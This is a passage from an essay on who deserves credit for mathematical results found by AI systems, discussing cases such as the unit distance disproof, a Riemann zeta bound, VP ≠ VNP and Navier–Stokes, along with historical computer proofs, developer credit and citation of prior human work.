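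This conclusion only rules out naming some candidates as the discoverer, so a paper could satisfy it by naming no discoverer at all. The same limit applies to Gowers's thought experiment, in which an autonomous AI leaves humans nothing to take credit for. He uses it to test the declaration's view that specific authors should take credit and responsibility for results, and he doubts that mathematicians should call such an AI's results undesirable. *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research* describes a hypothetical case with an even smaller human role, in which someone enters only axioms and rules of logic and the program produces new theorems.

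Harris takes Gowers to mean that an AI can be an author. He reports on Silicon Reckoner that Thomas Hales, who used computers to prove Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, declined to sign the declaration on the same grounds. According to Harris, both men see an AI as the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample. But in his post, Gowers argues only that no human should get the credit for it. Crediting the system also requires a reason to think that the success was the system's own.

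### What the system can do

The competence argument provides this reason. If a success is due to whoever's ability brought it about, and the proof exists because of what the system can do, then the proof is due to the system. The system's success rate in repeated runs already suggests that the disproof was not a fluke.

A result on the Riemann hypothesis also shows how much this ability can include. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the points where it equals zero) that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

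Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each work on part of a task. They ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. Sumner's messages during this time were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

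Claude got the new bound by combining two recent lines of work on the zeros with a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000. It then had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and go through 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. It offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the result, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then did so.

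Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped, so Sumner deserves some credit for persisting. But his messages contained no mathematics, and he hadn't asked for this result. In Sosa's terms, Claude was closer to the hunter, who picks a target, than to the archer in a competition. Anthropic calls the write-up "Claude's paper" and names Claude as the author of such work, whereas OpenAI signs with its own name.

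Other systems have had similar successes. Anthropic employees say that their model Claude Mythos can also disprove the unit distance conjecture, often by a different route from that of OpenAI's model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. They tested it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that the conjecture was false. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, a few hours apart, of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. It is unlikely that both companies proved the same conjecture in the same week by luck.

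On 1 August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to OpenAI's ten results and pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. But even many failures would not change who deserves credit for the solved problems.

### Describing and rewarding

People use "credit" to mean both a description of how a result came about and a reward for it, and the two are easy to confuse. A paper's statement that a model found the decisive construction is a description, so it is either true or false. When a university promotes someone for a proof, the promotion is a reward, which can be fitting or pointless but not true or false. The honesty and competence arguments support credit as description, but they don't show that anyone should reward a system.

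Many mathematicians already give AI descriptive credit. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). An acknowledgment can describe what the AI did without making it an author.

An author list is a clumsier way to describe an AI system's part in a discovery than a sentence in the paper. In February 2026, four physicists published a paper whose key breakthrough, in their view, had come from ChatGPT 5.2. The site where they posted it doesn't accept language models as authors, so they added Kevin Weil of OpenAI "on behalf of" the model, as the British newspaper Morning Star reports. They wanted to be open about the model's part, but their list names a person in place of the system they thought deserved the credit.

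### Appel and Haken, EQP and Shalosh B. Ekhad

Computers have helped prove major theorems for fifty years, and mathematicians have usually credited the people who programmed them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that every map must contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours checking that none of these could occur in the smallest possible map that needs a fifth colour.

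Appel and Haken got the credit for proving the four color theorem, and John Koch, who worked on the programs, was a co-author of one of their two main papers. The computer was not an author, although Appel and Haken later recalled that their program had begun to find cleverer approaches than they would have tried. They had devised both the plan of the proof and the procedure that the computer followed.

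The Robbins problem is closer to the present cases. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference when "or" joins several statements. The third, with + for "or" and n for "not", is

$$n(n(x+y)+n(x+n(y))) = x.$$

Neither Robbins nor the logician Alfred Tarski could settle the question. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that the equations are enough. It kept deriving new equations from old ones until it reached a condition that Steve Winker had already shown to be sufficient. McCune listed himself as the paper's only author, but in the abstract he credited EQP with finding the proof automatically.

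Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, went further and began in the late 1980s to list his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The computer was an AT&T 3B1, and "shalosh" and "ekhad" are Hebrew for "three" and "one". In 1990 a journal published a very short proof of a classical identity with Ekhad as sole author. After reading about the Leiden Declaration, Zeilberger (2026) predicted in *Opinion 196* that humans would soon do mathematics only for fun, except perhaps for about fifty professional "math grandmasters".

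In all three cases, the people who ran the program had also designed its method. McCune had not told EQP how to solve the Robbins problem in particular, but he wrote the rules it used to derive equations and choose which to pursue. Anyone could read those rules and see his ideas in the search. Nobody wrote a rule that led Claude to Bombieri's paper. Sumner had no hand in the mathematics and, so far as Anthropic reports, no special part in building the model. It was reasonable to credit McCune because so much of EQP's method was his, but that reason doesn't apply to a user like Sumner.

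### Must an author intend to be one?

Harris's own objection is that only something that intends to be an author should count as one. He asks why Gowers's autonomous AI would intend to be a mathematician rather than a TikTok influencer or a ballet dancer. In a comment under his post on Silicon Reckoner, he says he can't think of anyone who gets credit for an unintentional act, such as sneezing, but he can think of a case where someone would be blamed for one. If he had vomited on his neighbour in a train, a court would presumably have made him pay for the dry cleaning.

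A sneeze involves no skill, so it is no better a test than the falling blocks. It is also unclear which intention Harris requires. Someone who keeps a secret diary is its author because they intend to write it, even if they don't want to be known as an author. For a proof, the relevant intention would be to solve a problem, though not necessarily the one that gets solved. People deserve credit for theorems they discover while looking for something else, and Claude was looking for something else when it found the new bound.

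Whether a model intends anything depends on what an intention requires. Claude worked towards a goal when it studied the zeros, dropping ideas that failed, testing the rest and trying to refute its own result. If that is enough, it had the relevant intention. But Sosa's thermostat also has an aim, even though it doesn't act for reasons. Anthropic writes that Claude "was surprised" by its finding, but the company's wording is poor evidence about Claude's mind.

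So the objection has some force against admiring a system as one admires a person, but less against the claim that the system found the proof. Even if a chess program wants nothing, for example, it would be false to say that its owner had won the game.

Harris also argues that authorship is a social convention, which people will settle by political means, and he calls his own analysis "beside the point". Physicists seem to treat authorship this way. One policy for DØ, a large particle detector near Chicago, required authors to spend twelve hours a week on a range of tasks connected with the experiments. A commenter replies to Harris that nobody applied the word "fall" to robots before robots existed, but whether a robot can fall is not a political choice. Both have a point, because a journal can decide whose names to print above a proof, but that decision can't change who or what worked it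 out.

### The train to Philadelphia

Harris also compares the AI system to the train that took him from New York to a congress in Philadelphia. He writes that nobody suggested he should pay his fare to the train, although "the train did most of the work". He is surprised that some mathematicians make a fetish of "this particular form of industrial production".

This is a good argument against rewarding a system, because a fare is a payment and the train, unlike the railway company, has no use for money. But the train still carried Harris, and he would have been lying if he had told people in Philadelphia that he had walked from New York, even with a valid ticket. The honesty argument is only that people should not misrepresent the system's part in this way.

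The train also differs from the model because it supplied the power but not the route. People laid the track, drew up the timetable and drove the train. In the unit distance case, finding the route was the whole problem, and experts had failed to find one for eighty years. If a driverless vehicle found a pass through mountains that nobody had managed to cross, the passengers would still pay the company, but an honest mapmaker would not name the pass after a passenger who had done nothing to find it.

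### Proving without understanding

Another objection is that the system doesn't understand what it proves. Harris quotes the philosopher Carmody Grey, who wrote in the Financial Times in July 2026 that solving problems is not the same as intelligence. Grey says that computers do not think: "Humans think, using computers."

If credit depends on competence, a system may not need understanding to deserve it. Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that a chess-playing neural network beats people even though no human can look at its numbers and explain what insight it uses. He also recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A system can produce such a list, and Lean can check it, even if no one has settled what the system understands.

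But Nesterov adds that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever submitted an article that strictly follows Hilbert's definition. Mathematicians write for readers who want to see why a statement is true, so a bare list would be a smaller accomplishment than an ordinary proof. Recent models write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and answer questions about them, as Astra did when Moshkovitz asked what one part of a proof was for. Teachers ask such questions to find out whether a student has understood. A system that answers them well has at least some of the abilities that understanding gives to people.

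Grey could reply that the system still lacks a conscious grasp of the ideas, and nobody has shown otherwise. But mathematicians don't require discoverers to understand their own methods before giving them credit. Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down many correct formulas without proofs and said that a goddess had shown them to him, yet mathematicians credit him with them. His case shows that someone can deserve credit for a result without being able to explain how they reached it, though it can't show that consciousness is unnecessary, because Ramanujan was conscious.

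Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who supports the declaration, says in a statement published by the University of Edinburgh that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. If so, a machine's proof falls short of that goal until people have understood it. That leaves mathematicians with work to do, but the machine still found the proof.

### What use is credit to a machine?

A commenter on Harris's blog argues that holding someone accountable makes sense only if it can affect them, and that it doesn't meaningfully affect software on a server. A machine's accountability matters mainly for journals' authorship rules, but one can make a similar argument about credit. As far as anyone knows, a model gets no pleasure from praise, and it has no career to advance, so giving it credit seems pointless.

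This argument is convincing for rewards. A prize can encourage a mathematician to start on another hard problem, and a salary lets them do so. Giving the prize to Claude would achieve neither. But the argument fails for credit as a record of who did the work. Riemann gains nothing from having his hypothesis named after him, but it would be wrong to attribute it to someone else. The Association for Computing Machinery does not allow AI authors, but it lets papers list authors who died before publication if their family or estate agrees.

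Perhaps we owe the dead something because they were once people who could care about their reputation. We may owe a model nothing of the kind, but an accurate description of how a solution was found also helps readers. Hiring committees can use it to judge what a candidate can do, and other researchers can use it to decide which tool to try on their own problems.

Disclosing that a machine found a proof even protects the credit that people want for themselves. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász suggests in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people can value a human proof as a human achievement, much as they value handcrafted goods. A "handmade" label is worth something only if factories can't put it on their products. Mathematicians who want to keep a special place for human work therefore have their own reason to insist on this disclosure.

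Readers learn little from a model's name alone. "Claude" covers many models, some of them unreleased, and the name doesn't show how many subagents were running or what a person told them. Alpöge, for example, has credited Anthropic's models in two different ways. In July 2026 he announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old problem about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. He thanked a friend called Akhil for raising the question and Fable, "another close friend" in his description, for working during the World Cup final, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. In November he announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). The first announcement makes it sound as if the model did the work,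 and the second as if it was a collaborator. To know whether the model's part had changed, readers would need to see the prompts, the failed attempts and whatever Alpöge worked out himself.

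## The developers and their company

Alpöge at least named the model he worked with. OpenAI is the only author of the paper that disproved the unit distance conjecture, so the paper names neither the model nor the people who ran it. After Gasarch mentioned some of those people on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Fortnow, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI got in touch to disagree. Fortnow writes on the blog that Bubeck said the whole company had achieved the result, and that nobody should single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

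Bubeck's remark suggests an argument for crediting the developers with whatever their system finds. On this argument, the model refuted Erdős's conjecture because skilled people had made it good at mathematics, so its success is theirs. This "design argument" goes further than OpenAI did in August, when the company wrote that it would be dishonest to claim human authorship for proofs that a system had generated entirely. Both positions can be right only if OpenAI's people deserve credit for building the system and the system deserves credit for the proof.

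### One name for thousands of people

Fortnow agrees with Bubeck about the unit distance paper. The closest comparison he can find is the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson. Its author line has only "ATLAS Collaboration", the team behind one of CERN's detectors, but the paper lists nearly three thousand names at the end. He thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes its paper.

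Physicists who worked on ATLAS can point to their names on that list when they apply for jobs, which OpenAI's engineers can't do. One commenter on Fortnow's post calls the company's reason for naming nobody an excuse, and suspects that OpenAI is marketing itself before its shares go on sale. Whatever the motive, a company can name its people even if there are thousands of them, as ATLAS does.

ATLAS physicists built their detector partly to look for the Higgs boson, then ran it and analysed the data, whereas most of the people who worked on OpenAI's model presumably never thought about unit distances. Silicon Reckoner quotes the historian Peter Galison on a rule that another group of physicists made for contributors like these. In 1988, years before the first measurements, the council of the SLD, a detector at Stanford, decided that all the physicists in the collaboration would be named as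 authors on its physics papers, but that the engineers who had built the instrument would be named only on the first.

A company's name can also refer either to the people who did the work or to the legal entity that owns the results. If another firm bought OpenAI, it would get the models and any rights to what they produce, but it would not have disproved Erdős's conjecture. It makes sense to credit a group, since an orchestra can play well through the combined skill of its members. But that credit comes from what the members did, so it does not extend to shareholders.

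OpenAI's name on a paper doesn't show how much its people contributed, either. The company also signed its September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system". The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits AI, while the line beneath it credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". The Navier–Stokes and unit distance papers have the same author line, although people directed thousands of agents over several days for the first result and the second came from a single prompt.

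### Teachers, parents and toolmakers

The design argument relies on the general principle that if your skill gives someone or something an ability, you deserve credit for what that ability achieves. Teachers are a counterexample, because a good teacher deserves credit for a pupil's education but not for the theorems the pupil goes on to prove. Erdős's parents both taught mathematics, and he wouldn't have existed without them, but nobody credits them with proving his theorems.

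A defender of the developers can reply that a pupil is a person and can keep the credit, whereas a model is only a tool, so the credit should go to its developers. But people don't treat other tools this way. Ernst Ruska shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics, partly for designing the first electron microscope. George Palade, who used electron microscopes to discover structures inside cells, shared the 1974 prize in medicine for discoveries about how cells are organised. Ruska got no credit for what Palade saw, even though the microscope was only a tool.

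Palade, though, was a skilled user who prepared the specimens and worked out what the pictures showed. Someone who sends a model a bare prompt does nothing comparable. A better comparison is Pan-STARRS, a telescope survey in Hawaii that does most of the searching itself, using software to pick out moving objects in its images. Astronomers have named many comets after the survey. The design argument works well here because the people who built Pan-STARRS decided what a moving object looks like in the data and how to search for one, so each new comet is a success of their method.

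How much credit developers can claim for a result therefore depends on how much of the method they supplied. The builders of Pan-STARRS could explain how their system would find comets before it had found any, but before May 2026 nobody at OpenAI could have explained how to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

### What Deep Blue's and AlphaFold's developers won prizes for

Developers have won major prizes for what their systems did. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue did this in May 1997 by winning a six-game match against Garry Kasparov. The Fredkin Prize went to Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, who built the machine. IBM received the winner's share of the match purse, $700,000.

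None of Deep Blue's three designers could have beaten Kasparov at chess, but they had designed the system to do nothing else. Its special chips generated moves and scored positions, and the team, with help from grandmasters, decided which features of a position should count and by how much. They could not predict its moves, but they had devised its method and had set out to beat the champion.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction". The other half went to David Baker "for computational protein design". AlphaFold and the company got no share, and neither did most of the developers, since more than thirty people had signed the main AlphaFold paper and a science Nobel can go to three people at most.

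The Nobel citation credits Hassabis and Jumper for protein structure prediction in general, not for the shape of any particular protein, though AlphaFold had by then predicted about 200 million shapes. If a biologist uses one of these predictions to work out how a drug blocks an enzyme, the biologist deserves the credit for that discovery, even though it would have been much harder without Hassabis and Jumper.

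Both prizes rewarded people for building a system that could do a task they had chosen. OpenAI's staff can claim the same kind of credit for building a model that can do research mathematics, which may be a far greater achievement than disproving one conjecture. But a general system can succeed at tasks its developers never considered, by methods they don't know. In those cases, the link between their skill and the particular success is much weaker than it was for Deep Blue.

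### An ability that nobody taught on purpose

The link is weaker still if the developers didn't set out to teach the model mathematics. Feng, the mathematician who attributes most of AI models' mathematical ability to pattern matching at huge scale, told Harris that people overestimate how much of it comes from deliberate training. He says most academic mathematicians who work with AI companies only give feedback on the models or join side projects for fun. When he trained models himself, he did not pass on any of his own expertise.

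Harris had repeatedly heard the opposite, that mathematicians are deeply involved in training and that industrial secrecy hides the extent of their involvement. Feng has first-hand experience, but he was careful not to reveal any company's secrets, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The answer may also differ between companies.

If Feng is right, the developers are unlike the Deep Blue team, who built their chess knowledge into the machine. Even so, the model's ability isn't a lucky accident, because other people had access to much of the same published mathematics and could not build such a model from it. And if large-scale practice on problems with checkable answers matters more than Feng thinks, the developers trained the ability deliberately. But that wouldn't mean they solved the new problem themselves, just as a coach who sets and marks exercises doesn't solve the next problem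 the student faces.

If OpenAI's staff had been replaced by equally good engineers who had never heard of a number field, the new team might well have built a model that found the same proof. A team that knew plenty of number theory but was much worse at training models would probably have got no proof. The success depended on the developers' competence, as the design argument claims, but this was competence in engineering. It earns them credit for the model, but not for seeing how to generalise Erdős's grid.

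Besides building the model, some of OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems, ran the model on it, set up the grader and checked the answer. They deserve credit for this work too, but as users and checkers. Somebody outside the company could have done the same with access to the model.

### Before and after release

Fortnow's rule about authorship depends on that access. He regards developers as authors while their model is internal, but not after its release. Some researchers already follow this practice. According to Scientific American, Ragavan submitted a paper on the same day that Ananth and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, submitted another. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a research institute in Berkeley earlier that month and pursued it separately with OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Both papers credited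 the model with the core ideas behind their proofs, but neither listed OpenAI as an author.

The rule makes sense because, while a model is internal, the company's staff choose the problems, run the system and decide which answers to publish. After release, people outside the company do all this, and the developers become more like microscope manufacturers, who don't expect to be named as authors on their customers' papers. The developers will never see most of the papers that result from using the model, so they can't vouch for them or agree to be authors.

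But suppose an OpenAI employee gives a model a problem an hour before its release, a subscriber enters the same prompt an hour after, and both get the same proof. The developers did the same work for both, yet under Fortnow's rule they are authors of only the first proof. Building the model amounts to finding the proof either in both cases or in neither.

The second answer seems better. Release changes who the user is, so the company loses the credit its staff would have earned for choosing problems and checking answers. Its credit for building the model is the same before and after release. Fortnow's rule may be a sensible way to decide who signs a paper, but it doesn't track who worked out the proof.

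Allowing a company to be an author only while its model is private could also give it an unwelcome reason to try the model on every famous problem before letting anyone else use it. Companies already have commercial reasons to do this. The unit distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results all came from models the public could not use at the time.

### A mathematician that takes no prompts

Fortnow also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts. It reads papers and occasionally writes one of its own. He thinks the person who built it is the author.

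This is the developers' best case, because there is no user to compete with them for credit and perhaps no problem poser either. A developer who designed a new way to recognise promising questions might deserve a good deal of credit for the theorems the system found by using it. But having no rivals isn't enough to earn a developer credit. If the system kept working for thirty years after its developer's death and then proved something in a field that hadn't existed during the developer's life, it would be strange to say that the developer had just discovered a theorem.

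Fortnow contrasts this machine with an ordinary agent that somebody tells to be a research mathematician, and he leaves open who the author would be in that case. By his rule for released models, it should be the user. But the two systems could be almost identical, with the instruction to do mathematics built into one and typed into the other. Moving that instruction from the prompt into the software would then transfer authorship of every paper from the user to the builder, even if the proofs were identical.

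### Two ways to sign a proof

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's conjecture about the permanent of a matrix, and named different kinds of author. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's 70-page paper credits only Claude and that a Lean version runs to about 73,000 lines. Anthropic says an internal research model found the result and wrote both the paper and the formal proof, and that its researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI signs such papers with the company's name.

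The proofs also give different bounds. By the figures in Aaronson's blog post, Anthropic's result means that a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least about

$$n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

gates, where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound has the fourth root of log n in place of the cube root. In both cases the exponent keeps growing with n, so no polynomial is enough, but Anthropic's bound is stronger for large n. The best known method needs roughly $2^n$ gates, far more than either bound.

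Taken literally, the author lines credit Claude with the stronger bound and OpenAI's employees with the weaker one. Each company was following its usual practice, so the difference is no evidence that people did more of the work at OpenAI. Each name also advertises the company behind it. Because the design argument is unsound, "Claude" is the better description of where Anthropic's proof came from, though it leaves out the people who made Claude able to find it. If the argument were sound, OpenAI's way of signing would be the accurate one, and Anthropic would be giving its developers' credit to their product.

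### Who could receive a Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute can't leave the question of credit to the companies, because two of its million-dollar problems now have solutions from AI. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* notes that in September the institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled and promised to evaluate the work and assign credit under its prize rules. In a statement on 4 December, the institute acknowledged that it wrote those rules when computers and formal proof checking were far less developed, but it considers their principles still valid. Those principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

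Neither statement settles whether a company or an AI system can win. The institute's rules open the prizes to "any person" who isn't one of its insiders or a serving member of its boards. They don't mention AI, and only a very generous reading would count a model as a person. It's less clear whether a company counts. Lawyers often use "person" to include companies, and the American tax provision that the rules cite to define insiders covers some corporations. But the rules also allow the institute to pay a solver's heirs, and companies don't have heirs. The institute alone decides what the wording means.

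OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, The Next Web reports. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, accepts no submissions and looks for published solutions that mathematicians have accepted. It could still reward the people who directed OpenAI's agents, or the outside mathematicians whose unpublished research is at the centre of the dispute described in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the institute concluded that the system had done all the work that deserved a prize, there might be no person to pay.

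In the Riemann hypothesis case, credit could go to a particular person, Alpöge. He works for the company that developed Claude, but this gives him no better claim than an outsider who had worked with the model in the same way. His claim depends on what he contributed to the proof. His colleagues who trained Claude, like OpenAI's developers, can claim credit for the model but not for the theorem.

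Even if a suitable journal had published each proof on the day of its announcement, the institute's two-year wait would last until September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for Riemann. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the Riemann proof within a day, but this doesn't shorten the wait or replace acceptance by mathematicians. That may take longer, because the proof has 17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

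## The people whose earlier work the system used

The Clay Institute can share a prize with people whose earlier work a solution crucially depends on. For the Navier–Stokes problem, Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Neither of them took part in OpenAI's effort.

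When an AI system builds on earlier human work, people make several different complaints:

- Everyone whose writing is in the training data deserves a share of whatever the system finds.
- A particular result uses somebody's idea without citing it.
- Researchers who were close to a solution lost the recognition they would have had.

Complaints about uncredited earlier work need different kinds of support. A missing reference is fairly easy to prove, for example, while a claim that everyone whose work is in the training data should share the credit would need an argument about what authors deserve.

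### A share for everyone in the training data

The Leiden Declaration says technologies that rely heavily on "the published mathematical commons" undermine the traditional system of attribution. David Bachman, a mathematics professor who writes online as profbachman, explains why attribution matters in a piece also titled *The Leiden Declaration*. A mathematician may spend years on a theorem and get nothing directly except a line on their CV. Invitations, grants and promotions come later and depend largely on other people citing the theorem. If AI-generated proofs leave out those citations, the mathematician loses the main reward for the work.

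Saying that everyone whose work is in the training data shares the credit for every result would be a much stronger claim. Fortnow answers that mathematicians cite the earlier work they use but don't make the people who wrote it co-authors. Gowers points out that human mathematicians also learn from papers. Erdős learned number theory partly from books, and nobody gives his teachers or the people who wrote those books a share of the credit for his theorems.

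Unlike a student, a company copies far more text than anyone could read, usually without asking, and sells access to the result. These differences may give authors a claim to payment, or to a say in how companies use their work, but they don't show that someone who wrote a probability textbook helped to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

More importantly for credit, a model can use an idea from its training data without any record of the source, whereas a mathematician who uses somebody else's lemma can often remember where they read it and tell colleagues who ask. For example, people had to trace the origin of the main tool in the unit distance proof. So the declaration's concern about attribution is justified, even if most people whose work is in the training data deserve no share of the credit for a given proof.

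Better citations wouldn't solve the whole problem. Bachman notes that mathematicians normally cite only the work they use directly. Suppose an AI proof relies on a human theorem, and ten later AI proofs rely on the first one. Only the first has to cite the human. As AI produces more of the literature, human names will drop out of the references, and Bachman thinks we may have to accept this to get faster progress. It already happens without AI, since nobody cites Newton when they use calculus. Newton deserves no less credit as a result, but a young mathematician may need citations to get a job.

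### Tracing an answer to its sources

Tracing would help if people could measure how much each training text contributed to an answer. A natural definition compares the actual model with one that never saw the text. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives the answer y, and p₋z(y) is the probability after training without the text z, then the influence of z is

$$I(z) = \log p(y) - \log p_{-z}(y).$$

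Researchers can't afford to retrain a large model once for every text to measure each text's influence on an answer. They can instead estimate that influence by calculating how strongly training on the text shifts the model's parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. But this requires access to the model and its training data, which companies such as OpenAI keep private.

Even an exact measurement of a text's influence could mislead. Suppose ten papers explain the same lemma, and the model's proof depends on it. Removing any one paper makes almost no difference, so each has an influence close to zero, but removing all ten might make the proof impossible. Reliably finding such cases would require testing groups of texts, and just 300 texts form about $10^{90}$ groups. A text can also have a large influence for the wrong reason, perhaps because the model learned from it some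 notation that appears throughout the answer.

Searching the training data for passages that resemble the answer works well for copied sentences, but it can miss a mathematical idea restated in completely different words and notation. Finding the same idea in an older paper also doesn't show whether the model took it from there or rediscovered it. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that outsiders have little ability to audit where a closed model's ideas came from.

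### The complaint about OpenAI's ten results

A missing citation is easier to establish, because the critic only has to find the idea in an earlier publication. Mathematicians did this with OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, which the company had announced as the first progress on the main questions in at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts went through the nearly 250-page paper and some grew frustrated.

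One of the results improves the best estimate of how tightly equal balls can fill a space with 1,000 dimensions or more. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. Howlett reports that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as the company's own. Miller says that OpenAI effectively plagiarised his research, and that the practice looks deliberate and "completely systematic".

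The other result concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler, finite groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's model found a group that isn't. The key step combines ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. Thom calls the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

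Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, objects mainly to the announcement. The two papers show that people had been making progress on the question. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and he blames the company's publicity, which he thinks was meant to sound as impressive as possible. In response, OpenAI made the wording of its announcement more accurate.

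The correction retracts the original announcement's claim about the lack of progress, but it contains no admission of misconduct. Miller's charge that the omissions were deliberate is harder to prove than the fact that a reference was missing. Fournier-Facio's account of the staff is evidence against the charge, and carelessness is a more plausible explanation. A literature search like the one Claude ran on its Riemann zeta result might have found Miller's paper.

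The omission affects how much credit the system deserves, whatever the reason for it. If the sphere-packing proof depends on Miller's argument, Miller and his collaborator deserve credit for that argument, and the system deserves credit only for what it added. Thom's case is similar, except that he had published both ideas and the model was the first to combine them in this way. That combination was a discovery, though a smaller one than the announcement suggested.

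### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes dispute began a month later, and it involves both published ideas and unpublished work. The equations describe the velocity u and the pressure p of a fluid that can't be compressed:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here ν is the viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion, and f is an external force. Setting ν = 0 gives the Euler equations. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

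Fefferman's description allows four answers. A solution can prove either that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts (statements A and B) or that it can break down under a smooth force (C and D). OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its system had proved C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a shrinking vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The speed grows without limit, although the total energy stays finite. The official wording allows an outside force, but people often picture the problem without one, and the proof doesn't settle that version.

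Allowing a force does not make the problem easy. You could choose any motion with a singularity and let f be whatever makes the equation balance, but f would then usually have a singularity too. To avoid this, the other terms have to become enormous and still cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

### The programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Quanta Magazine traces the modern search for singularities to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer models to study the Euler equations in a cylinder. Computer-assisted methods then came to dominate the field. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa instead developed techniques that don't rely on computers.

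The two men build an infinite sequence of layers, each of which solves the equations without a singularity, and combine them into a new solution that has one. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method did not meet the requirements of the Clay problem. The remaining step was to find a similar sequence of layers whose combined force was smooth.

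Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took this as their starting point. They worked together for about a year, without their employers' official involvement, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained singularities with smooth forces for the Euler equations and for a related system. A Lean check confirmed the proof a week later. He called the first AI-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read.

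Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but released them just before midnight on 7 September because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". He also wrote that the basic idea came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not from him, Alpöge or a language model, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Buckmaster and Alpöge believed they had a similar result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but had not finished checking it.

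### Ten thousand agents

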